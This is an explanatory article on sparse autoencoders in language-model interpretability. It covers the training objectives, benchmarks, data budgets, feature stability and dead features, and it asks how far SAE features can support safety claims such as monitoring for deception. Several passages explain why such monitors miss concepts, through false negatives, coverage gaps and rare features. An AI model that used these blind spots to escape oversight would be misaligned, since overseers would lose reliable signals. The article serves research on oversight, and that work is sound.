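# When a sparse autoencoder is trained well enough to support safety claims

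## What a sparse autoencoder does and what a safety claim asks of it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a short list of active units, or features. If training has gone well, a person can name many of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, use SAEs to identify which concepts a model is handling at a given moment. They train the SAE on a large sample of the model's activity, without labels, and afterwards look at what each feature responds to.

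Neuroscientists proposed decades ago that the brain codes information with a few active signals out of many. Engineers built dictionary learning algorithms that split a signal into a few entries from a large learned list. In 2023, researchers used SAEs to apply this approach to language models. A year later, Anthropic had trained an SAE with about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had trained one with 16 million on GPT-4.

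Developers now cite SAE features as evidence about safety, as Anthropic does in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A feature labelled "deception" might fire during a test, or not fire at all. How strongly either result supports a safety claim depends on how well the SAE was trained and on what the developer infers from the result.

### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

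A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers, called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many SAE experiments use, the vector has 2,304 entries. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and most SAEs are trained on activations from that stream.

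Reading such a vector one entry (one neuron) at a time mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an analyst learns very little from knowing that it is active.

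The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold only 2,304 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. If each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are present at once, they interfere with each other so little that the model still works. Each neuron then takes part in many concepts, so researchers search for the directions instead of studying individual neurons.

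*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that superposition remains unproven in large models. Neurons that respond to several concepts can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on/off neuron and four equally common concepts, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is right about A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The neuron that mixes two concepts gives the lower loss, even though there is no superposition. Barez and colleagues also note that dictionary learning can produce interpretable features where there is no superposition, so readable features from an SAE don't prove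 that the model stores its concepts in superposition.

### The equations

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into a list f of feature activations, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets most of its inputs to zero, W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Feature i therefore has two parts: a row of W_enc, which determines when it fires, and a column of W_dec, the direction d_i that it adds to the reconstruction x̂. (Many papers say "latent" for what is called a feature here.) The number of features is the width of the SAE, usually many times the length of x, and the full set of learned features is its dictionary. In its original form, training minimises

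loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations, weighted by λ. The SAE could reduce this penalty by halving every f_i and doubling the length of every d_i, which would leave just as many features active. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fix each d_i at length one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead multiply each f_i in the penalty by the length of d_i.

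As a toy example, suppose a sparse autoencoder has three dictionary directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and receives the activation x = (1, 2). Its offsets are zero, and its encoder and decoder use the same directions. The encoder scores each direction by its dot product with x, which gives 1.0, 2.0 and 2.2. If only one feature may be active, the code is (0, 0, 2.2). The decoder returns 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76), which differs from x by (−0.32, 0.24), a squared error of 0.16.

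With two active features, the reconstruction error can be zero. The codes (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2/3, 5/3) both rebuild x exactly, but an analyst would read them as different concepts. The L1 penalty is 3λ for the first code and 7/3 λ for the second, so it favors the second whether or not the language model uses d₃. If the penalty simply counted active features, it would be 2λ for both codes, and the one-feature code, with a total loss of 0.16 + λ, would beat them both once λ passed 0.16. So λ, which the person training the SAE chooses, helps determine how many concepts appear to be in the activation. Real dictionaries have the same problem on a much larger scale, and Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as one workable approximate decomposition, not as the true features.

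The L1 penalty also has a side effect called shrinkage. Let only d₃ fire in the toy case, with λ = 0.4. The loss is then (2.2 − f)² + 0.16 + 0.4f, which is smallest at f = 2.0 and not at the accurate 2.2. The squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.20, and the feature reads low even though it is plainly active. Much of the later design work has been an attempt to get sparsity without this cost. The main designs enforce sparsity as follows:

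- ReLU with L1: the encoder sets negative scores to zero, and the loss charges for the sum of what is left.
- TopK, from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*: the encoder keeps the k highest scores on each token and zeroes the rest, with no penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*: training keeps the n × k highest scores across a batch of n tokens, so that some tokens get more than k features and others fewer.
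- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*: each feature learns its own threshold, below which it outputs zero, and the loss charges for the number of active features.
- Matryoshka, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*: the loss requires smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one to rebuild x on their own, with BatchTopK supplying the sparsity in the Gemma-2-2B experiments.

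JumpReLU's thresholds affect when a feature counts as having fired. Suppose a feature scores 2.0 when its concept is present and 0.3, from interference, when it is absent. A plain ReLU lets both scores through, so the feature gives a false positive. Lowering the encoder's offset by 0.5 removes the false positive but also cuts the genuine score to 1.5. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 blocks the 0.3 and leaves the 2.0 unchanged. Training the thresholds is difficult because the number of active features changes in jumps, so there is no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use scores close to a threshold to estimate how the average loss would change if the threshold moved.

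BatchTopK also uses a threshold, but only after training. During training, whether a feature stays active on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch, which would make the rule unsuitable for a monitor. A single threshold for the whole dictionary then replaces the batch rule. The number of active features can vary greatly between tokens. In one such SAE, some tokens activated a single feature and others more than 80.

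Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, the tendency of wide dictionaries to replace general features with narrow ones. They are trained so that the first m₁ features reconstruct x as well as they can alone, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full width. The early features have to be broadly useful because the smallest reconstruction uses only them.

### The standard measurements

Three numbers appear in nearly every SAE paper. L0 is the average number of active features per token:

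L0 = E[number of features i with f_i(x) > 0]

where E means the average over tokens. TopK designs set it directly, through k. The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries all had an L0 below 300. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation. If the average error were 0.16, as in the toy example, and the average squared distance of activations from their mean were 2, explained variance would be 1 − 0.16/2 = 0.92.

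Loss recovered asks what happens to the language model when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. Let H_orig be the model's normal next-token loss, H* its loss with the reconstruction swapped in, and H₀ its loss with the activation set to zero:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.5 under the reconstruction and 12.0 under zeroing (invented figures). The score is then (12.0 − 2.5)/(12.0 − 2.0), or 95%. Gao and colleagues object to the zeroing baseline because zeroing the residual stream makes the model's predictions so bad that even a poor reconstruction can get a high score.

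These numbers describe a dictionary as a whole and are silent on whether any one feature matches a concept. For that, most researchers turn to a suite of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled and ran on more than 200 SAEs. Besides loss recovered, it contains seven tests:

- Sparse probing picks the few features (often just one) that differ most between texts with and without a labelled concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can spot the concept from those features alone.
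- Automated interpretability has one language model describe a feature from texts that activate it, then measures how well a model using only that description can predict which other texts will.
- Absorption measures how far a general feature, such as "starts with S", goes quiet on words where more specific features have taken over its job.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on male professors and female nurses only, zeroes the features most tied to gender, and measures how much better the classifier then identifies profession in a balanced sample.
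- Targeted probe perturbation zeroes the features most tied to one class and checks that the classifier for that class suffers while the classifiers for other classes do not.
- RAVEL copies selected feature values from one entity to another, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan, and checks that other facts, such as the language of Paris being French, survive.
- Unlearning forces features associated with hazardous biology to negative values and measures how far accuracy on biology questions falls while accuracy on unrelated subjects holds.

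Most of these tests need labelled data, so they cover only concepts for which someone has a dataset, such as spelling, professions, product categories and cities. A good score on those concepts may not carry over to one like "the model suspects that this is a test". The tests also differ in reliability. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) recommends dropping spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

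### Four claims that need different evidence

Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful decomposition. Researchers should be able to describe when each feature is active and how it affects later parts of the model, and the features together should account for a significant portion of what the layer does. Safety work relies on all three. It also relies on a feature's inactivity being evidence that what it represents is absent, which the three conditions only imply. It is easy to conflate these four claims in a sentence like "we monitored the deception features and found no problem".

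#### Presence: the feature fired, so the model represents X

Showing that a concept is present when a feature fires requires evidence about false positives, the cases where the feature fires without the concept. Templeton and colleagues tested for these carefully with a feature they came to call "code error". It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on typos in ordinary English, which ruled out a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero, so it was not just detecting typos in code.

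How strongly a feature activates also matters. For four other features, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate how well roughly 1,000 activations of each matched the feature's proposed meaning. Strong activations matched well, and weak ones less so. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A presence claim therefore needs a stated activation threshold and an error rate measured at that threshold.

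Even a clean result supports a weaker claim than a label like "deception" implies. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against concluding much from their existence, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. A feature that fires on every passage about deceit will also fire when the model summarises a novel about a swindler. To link the feature to the model's own behaviour, a developer has to compare cases where the model deceives someone with cases where it only processes text about deceit.

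#### Absence: no feature fired, so X is not there

The danger here is a false negative, because a feature can pass every check above and still miss many of the cases it seems to cover. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing width on a small model of children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 features, a single feature fired on female words such as "she", "her" and "girl", and on names such as Lily and Sue. In the one with 1,000 features, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate feature represented that name. Someone using the general feature to check for female characters would miss Lily, and examining the texts where the feature does fire would not reveal the gap.

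To find a feature's misses, a researcher has to start with inputs known to contain X and count how often the feature fails to fire. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, can help. If the probe finds X in an activation where the feature is silent, the information was present and the feature missed it. Templeton and colleagues say they found misses harder to measure than false positives, because it is hard to gather texts about a concept without bias, especially when the concept is abstract. Their basic check was that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. This is some evidence that the bridge feature is reliable, but there is no similar article to test on for concealed intentions, where an all-clear would matter most.

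#### Cause: changing the feature changes the behaviour

Establishing this requires intervening on the feature, because observing when it fires shows only correlation. When Templeton and colleagues forced the code error feature to a high value on a prompt with correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they forced it strongly negative on buggy code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. These interventions show that the feature affects how the model treats the code.

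How far researchers push a feature's activation limits what they can conclude from the result. In the best-known demonstration, they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can drive behaviour far outside its normal range, but not whether it does so at ordinary strength, which a monitor depends on.

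Barez and colleagues split the causal question into three tests. The necessity test removes the feature and measures the loss of the behaviour:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the feature removed / normal performance)

The sufficiency test leaves only the feature in place and measures how much of the behaviour survives. The specificity test compares the feature's effect on the target behaviour with its effect on a set of control behaviours. Results can differ across tests. For example, a feature may steer the model well but score near zero on necessity because other features represent the same concept and compensate when it is removed, so turning it off would be a poor safeguard.

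#### Completeness: the dictionary lists what matters

An audit that searches a dictionary for dangerous features can find a dangerous concept only if the dictionary has a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues tested this kind of coverage on a harmless topic, the London boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their dictionary of 34 million features.

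They could see the shortfall only because they had a list of boroughs from outside the SAE. The dictionary itself doesn't show what is missing, and overall scores are weak guides. On synthetic data with known answers, three of four designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) explained about 71% of the variance but recovered 7–9% of the true directions. An SAE can still represent something without a dedicated feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. The reconstruction may therefore keep the information, but an auditor who searches by label would have to guess the right combination in advance to find it.

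## How much training data is enough

An SAE can learn a feature only for something that occurs in the activations it trains on, so the number of activations limits which concepts its dictionary can cover. That number also affects whether a second training run would find the same features. SAEs are usually trained on hundreds of millions to billions of activations, and OpenAI used 40 billion for its 16-million-feature dictionary on GPT-4. Two papers from late 2026 suggest that far fewer are enough for good reconstruction, but one of them also shows that reconstruction becomes good well before the features stabilize.

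### What one training step uses

At each training step, the SAE encodes and reconstructs a batch of activations, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, gives batch sizes of 2,048 or 4,096 and a default of 200,000 steps. At the larger batch size, that comes to 819 million activations. A training recipe Anthropic posted in January 2025 on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, raises the batch size to 32,768.

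A feature learns mainly from the activations on which it fires, so only a small part of each batch is useful to it. In an SAE with 16,384 features and an L0 of 80, the average feature fires on 10 of the 2,048 activations in a batch. With 34 million features and an L0 of 300, it would fire about once in 27 steps, even with batches of 4,096. Features rarer than the average learn from even fewer activations. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, for an isolated feature active with probability ρ, averaging over inputs multiplies the gradient for its decoder direction by ρ. The rarer the feature, the smaller the correction for the same error in that direction.

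### How Anthropic and OpenAI set budgets in 2024

The compute needed to train an SAE grows with its width multiplied by the number of training steps, so for a fixed amount of compute, doubling the width halves the number of steps. To find the best split, Anthropic's researchers trained SAEs with many combinations of width and number of steps on a four-layer model and recorded which reached the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Templeton and colleagues did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. The best width and the best number of steps both grew as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. They used these trends to choose the number of steps for the SAE with 34 million features.

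Suppose the best width grows as compute to the power 0.6 and the best number of training steps as compute to the power 0.4 (these exponents are invented). With ten times the compute, the best dictionary is then four times as wide and is trained for 2.5 times as many steps. The larger dictionary has a lower loss, but each of its features gets fewer activations during training than each feature in the smaller one.

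Gao and colleagues doubted that this was the right target. Low loss is the goal for a language model because people want its predictions, but they train an SAE to get its features. A wider dictionary can reach a lower loss more easily whether or not its features are better. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs until the loss stopped improving. The number of tokens this took grew as dictionary width to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary ten times as wide needs about 4.5 times as many tokens, which leaves each feature with less than half the training signal. They point out that the trend has to break somewhere, since the signal per feature would otherwise approach zero.

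A theoretical result gives another reason not to judge a budget by loss alone. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers concepts that a model represents as multi-dimensional shapes instead of single directions. In one regime of the paper's theory, an SAE uses so many features to cover these shapes that it learns far fewer distinct concepts than its width would allow.

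### Most benchmark scores level off early

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much worse an SAE becomes when it trains on less data. They trained four designs (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on middle-layer activations from three open models, Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. The dictionaries had 16,384 or 65,536 features for the first two models and 65,536 for Qwen3-8B. Each reference SAE had a budget of 500 million activations from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. For the smaller budgets, the researchers kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the same stream (5, 25 or 50 million activations). The language model still had to process the full stream, so this method saves SAE training and storage but not the compute needed to run the model.

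Reconstruction came close to that of the reference SAE, trained on 500 million activations, with far less data. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 features and k = 80, loss recovered was 97.9% at 5 million activations, 98.5% at both 25 and 50 million, and 98.7% at 500 million. At 5 million, the SAE failed to recover 2.1% of the loss, compared with 1.3% for the reference, so it increased the model's loss about 1.6 times as much. Most of that difference was gone by 25 million.

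The SAEBench scores were less regular. On Gemma-2-2B, automated interpretability scores at 5 million activations were below the reference by an average of 0.032 for BatchTopK and 0.020 for ReLU, on a scale from 0 to 1. By 50 million, the difference was within the noise. Single-feature probing improved slightly with more data for ReLU and showed no reliable trend for BatchTopK. The BatchTopK averages come from only four pairs of SAEs, so a test on them could easily miss a real difference.

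Absorption, by contrast, got worse with more training data. In the ReLU dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, the absorption score, where 1 means no absorption, was on average 0.098 lower at 500 million activations than at 5 million, possibly because a specific feature needs enough examples to form before it can replace a general feature on some inputs. In the dictionaries trained on more data, a general feature's failure to activate could therefore be weaker evidence that its concept is absent.

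Scores on the unlearning test for hazardous biology varied most. The score for one JumpReLU dictionary with 65,536 features rose from 0.043 at 5 million activations to 0.308 at 500 million, while the score for the sparsest ReLU dictionary of the same width fell from 0.154 to 0.030. A developer who wants an SAE for unlearning would have to test the particular dictionary, since neither the amount of training data nor the other scores predict the result.

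### Same counterpart, different feature

Two dictionaries can have similar scores but different features. To compare dictionaries, Ghosh and colleagues used Hungarian matching, which pairs each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize the total similarity. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

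Pairing the closest features first can miss the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A₁ has cosine similarities of 0.9 with B₁ and 0.8 with B₂, while A₂ has 0.8 with B₁ and 0.1 with B₂. Pairing A₁ with B₁, the closest match, leaves A₂ with B₂, for a total of 1.0. Hungarian matching instead pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, for a total of 1.6.

The researchers ran the matching once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. A feature has a counterpart in the reference dictionary if both runs match it to the same partner. It counts as shared if its cosine with that partner is also above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which leaves room for real differences. But it is far above chance, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02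 in absolute value.

| Model and design | Counterpart, 5M → 50M | Shared, 5M | Shared, 25M | Shared, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 76.2% → 85.3% | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 66.6% → 83.5% | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 69.9% → 82.5% | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 66.1% → 84.7% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 73.9% → 79.9% | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
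| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 47.2% → 69.4% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

After training on 50 million activations, the Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK dictionaries were already close to the reference in reconstruction but shared less than 30% of its features. This share depends heavily on the cosine similarity required to count a feature as shared. For Qwen3-8B with BatchTopK, trained on the same number of activations, it is 73% at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

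A feature that has a counterpart in another SAE shows only weak agreement between the two. In one example from a ReLU dictionary, a feature in the 5-million SAE responds to words about medicine, especially cancer. Its counterpart in the reference SAE responds to mathematical expressions and code, although the average cosine between them is between 0.4 and 0.6. In a pair with a cosine above 0.8, both features respond to comparatives, such as those followed by "than". A developer who retrains an SAE therefore can't carry a label like "deception" over to the matched feature without checking it again.

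The other 71% of the Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK features are not necessarily undertrained. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights also learn partly different features, and Ghosh and colleagues did not compare two separate 500-million runs to see how much agreement is possible. Their agreement figures may also be too high. In two of the three example pairs they publish, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. The runs probably shared starting weights, which may explain some of the agreement.

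### When more data should give the same features

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a smaller sample leads to the same dictionary. Let one SAE train on N activations and another on a fixed random fraction of them, such as 1%. As N grows without limit, the encoder and decoder directions of the two SAEs converge, apart from the order in which the features are listed, if four conditions hold:

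- Common objective: both runs have the same design, preprocessing and loss, and sampling leaves the mix of activations unchanged.
- Statistical consistency: for every possible setting of the weights, the average loss on each sample approaches the average over the whole population of activations.
- Optimisation consistency: as data grows, training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
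- Identifiability: only one dictionary, apart from order, has the lowest loss on the whole population, and any clearly different dictionary does measurably worse.

The proof uses the conditions in order. Both samples come to define nearly the same loss, both training runs get close to its minimum, and only one dictionary is at that minimum.

More data directly helps with the second condition, but it may do nothing for the fourth. If two quite different dictionaries tie for the lowest loss, two runs can settle on different ones however long they train. SAE training can also stop at a solution that is good but not the best. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to predict how much agreement to expect at 50 million activations. The rise from 2.2% to 28.9% shows that data matters over this range, but not where the agreement would level off.

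### Less data or less training?

An SAE trained on fewer activations may also get fewer updates, and the two problems have different remedies. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed across budgets. They also write that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048. These descriptions can't both be right, because the second would mean about 244,000 steps for 500 million activations and only 2,400 for 5 million. A run of 2,400 steps would also end before the sparsity penalty reached full strength, which takes 5,000 steps.

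The sparsity figures suggest that the warm-up finished. With the strongest penalty, 0.06, the narrower ReLU dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had an L0 of 83 at 5 million activations and 84 at 500 million. If the penalty had reached only half its full value, L0 should have been closer to 271, the figure for the reference run with a penalty of 0.03. So the small run probably had either more than 2,400 steps or a shorter warm-up. Until someone establishes which, the low share of common features at 5 million could partly reflect feature directions that were still changing when training ended.

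In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) fix the total number of presentations (activations the optimiser processes) and vary how many of them are unique. An SAE trained on a small buffer of stored activations therefore goes through the buffer many times. Their main experiment consists of 96 BatchTopK runs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, with k = 32, widths from 16,000 to 128,000, and 128 million to 1.28 billion presentations.

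Repeating activations did not fully make up for having fewer unique ones. With 128 million presentations and the narrowest dictionary, explained variance was 0.580 when the buffer held 1 million activations and 0.639 when every activation was new. But the buffer could be much smaller than the number of presentations with little loss. At 1.28 billion presentations, the smallest tested buffer that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance was 20 million activations for 16,000 features. It doubled each time the width doubled, reaching 160 million for 128,000 features, so the ratio was roughly 1,200 unique activations per feature at every width. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, at about 2,500 per feature, would exceed this ratio, though the ratio probably won't carry over exactly to another model and sparsity.

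Koriagin and colleagues summarise the value of repetition as an effective number of activations:

N_eff = U [1 + R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))], with R = N/U − 1

Here U is the number of unique activations, N the number of presentations, R the average number of repeats, and R* a fitted constant that sets how soon repeats stop helping. When R is much smaller than R*, a repeat is worth almost as much as a new activation. R* is about 24 for the narrowest dictionary and 8 for the widest, so wide dictionaries benefit less from repetition. For example, 64 passes over a buffer of 20 million activations give the narrowest dictionary 1.28 billion presentations, which are worth about 465 million new activations.

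Reusing a smaller buffer saves a lot of storage, since 1.28 billion activations from Llama-3.1 8B take up 9.5 terabytes and 20 million take up about 150 gigabytes. The same levelling-off appeared in other layers, in three sizes of Qwen3, and with TopK and JumpReLU. But each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers chose the buffer size by explained variance. Automated interpretability scores came close to their best only with larger buffers (160 million activations instead of 40 million at a width of 32,000), although the differences were small. Absorption again rose with more unique activations at two of the three widths tested. Koriagin and colleagues also did not match features between runs, so their results don't show whether repetition makes features more reproducible. It would help to train one SAE on ten passes over 50 million activations and compare its features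 with those of an SAE trained on 500 million unique activations.

### Counting examples of a rare concept

Averages over a whole dictionary are weak evidence about rare concepts. If a concept appears in a fraction p of tokens, say one in ten million, and tokens are independent, then a training set of U tokens contains pU examples of it on average. The chance that the set contains none is (1 − p)^U, or about e^(−pU).

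| Unique activations | Expected examples | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.5 | 61% |
| 25 million | 2.5 | 8% |
| 50 million | 5 | 0.7% |
| 500 million | 50 | practically zero |

If a concept appears in one token in ten million, a sample of 5 million activations will more likely than not contain no example of it, and an SAE trained on that sample would then have no basis for learning a feature for it. The SAE's explained variance would be almost the same whether or not it learned the feature, because such rare tokens contribute next to nothing to an average. Training on the same buffer again doesn't help because, as Koriagin and colleagues note, repetition gives the optimiser more chances to fit the existing activations but adds no new ones.

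Real text makes this problem worse because its tokens are not independent. If the concept always appears in passages of ten tokens, the 50 examples in 500 million tokens come from about five passages. Someone who trains on only the first 5 million tokens then has a 95% chance of missing the concept, and otherwise gets ten nearly identical examples. Sampling 1% of the activations from a much longer stream, as Ghosh and colleagues did, avoids most of this clustering.

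An SAE can also fail to learn a concept that appears in its training data. By the gradient rule above, a feature active on one token in ten million gets an average correction about 50,000 times smaller than one active on 0.5% of tokens, for the same error. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an example from image models. The SAE was trained on bird photographs, very few of which showed a bird with purple underparts. When the researchers found the feature that best matched this attribute and used it to retrieve four images, none of the birds had purple underparts. A best match always exists, so an analyst who searches for a rare concept will get a feature back even if the SAE never learned that concept.

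### Which activations to train on

Most researchers train SAEs on general web text and then look for useful features. *Domain Specific SAEs*, a forum post, argues that this procedure doesn't target safety-relevant features. Widening the dictionary and adding more web text until such features appear takes a lot of compute. If a concept appears once per ten million tokens, collecting 500 examples takes 5 billion tokens. Making the concept a hundred times more common in the training mix reduces that to 50 million.

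Ghosh and colleagues tested farthest-point sampling, a general way of choosing more varied data. It repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those it has already picked, so it favours unusual activations over typical ones. On Gemma-2-2B at 5 million activations, the chosen vectors were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream, while random sampling left the average length unchanged. Farthest-point sampling therefore breaks the first condition of the theorem, since the two SAEs no longer train on the same mix of activations.

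Reconstruction was worse with farthest-point sampling than with random sampling. For the BatchTopK dictionary with 16,384 features and k = 80, loss recovered at 5 million activations was 95.1%, compared with 97.9% for random sampling. Random sampling also did better at removing spurious correlations. Farthest-point sampling scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons across all models, designs and budgets, but sparsity may explain part of that. On ordinary text, the BatchTopK dictionary trained with farthest-point sampling activated 51 features per token instead of 80, and the dictionaries with fewer active features generally scored higher on interpretability under random sampling too.

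The drop from 80 to 51 matters for monitoring. BatchTopK sets its threshold from training activations, and a threshold fitted to unusually long vectors is probably too high for ordinary ones. An SAE trained on one kind of text could similarly fire too rarely or too often on the text it is meant to monitor. Even if the features carry over, the threshold needs checking on data from the intended setting, such as conversations with users.

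Choosing data by topic has a more direct effect. Anthropic researchers looked for features specific to bioweapons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found few, even in the dictionary with 34 million features (*Circuits Updates*, September 2024). The most relevant features concerned material useful for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. After the researchers added synthetic texts about bioweapons to the SAE's training data, the feature that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to passages about modifying pathogens, for example to help a virus evade defences. Another important feature responded to the spread of viral particles.

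This is an early result without error rates, and Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. It does show that a feature can be missing because of the autoencoder's training mix rather than the language model, which must already have represented something about these topics for the new features to pick up. A feature learned from synthetic text may respond to the style of the generated documents as well as their subject. Testing it on real documents about the same subject, and on synthetic documents about harmless subjects, would show which it has learned.

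## Dead features

A dead feature is one that never fires over a long run of tokens. It takes up a place in the dictionary but adds nothing to the reconstruction and can never trigger a monitor. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found that about 2% of features were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35% in their dictionary of 4 million and 65% in their dictionary of 34 million, which left the largest with about 12 million live features. The same year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI lost up to 90% of features in runs without countermeasures, but only 7% in their 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4. That dictionary had about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic's largest, which was about twice the size.

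### How a feature stops learning

The gradients of the squared error show why a feature depends on the activations that make it fire. Write e = x − x̂ for the reconstruction error on one activation, and w_i for feature i's row of the encoder. The gradients are then

for the decoder direction d_i: −2 f_i e

for the encoder row w_i: −2 (d_i · e) x if the feature fires, and 0 if it does not

When f_i = 0, the gradients for feature i's encoder and decoder weights are both zero. A feature that is inactive on one batch can still be updated on the next, but one that is inactive on every input receives no gradient, so gradient descent alone can't revive it.

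*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two ways a feature can die. Its score can be negative on every input, so the ReLU sets it to zero. In a TopK design, a feature with positive scores can also die if other features always score higher. In the earlier toy example with one active feature, d₁ scored 1.0 but was set to zero because d₃ scored 2.2. If other features outscored d₁ on every activation, it would be dead.

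Allowing more active features (a larger k) eases the competition. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) describes SAEs with 9,216 features, trained on text embeddings for medical search. In these SAEs, 29% of features were dead at k = 64, 14% at k = 128 and 4% at k = 256.

### The rate depends on how researchers count

Researchers can't test a feature on every possible input, so they choose a window of tokens and count the features that never fire in it. By the earlier formula for missing a rare concept, a feature that fires on a fraction p of tokens has probability e^(−pW) of never firing in W tokens, which is one half when p = 0.69/W.

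The windows for declaring a feature dead differ by a factor of 100. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a test on synthetic data with known concepts, uses 1 million samples. Some researchers set a minimum firing rate instead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) appears to count a feature as alive only if it fires on at least about 1 in 1,000 activations.

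| Source | When a feature counts as dead | Firing rate near the borderline |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | Silent for 10 million tokens | 1 in 14 million |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Silent for 1 million samples | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Fires on fewer than 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
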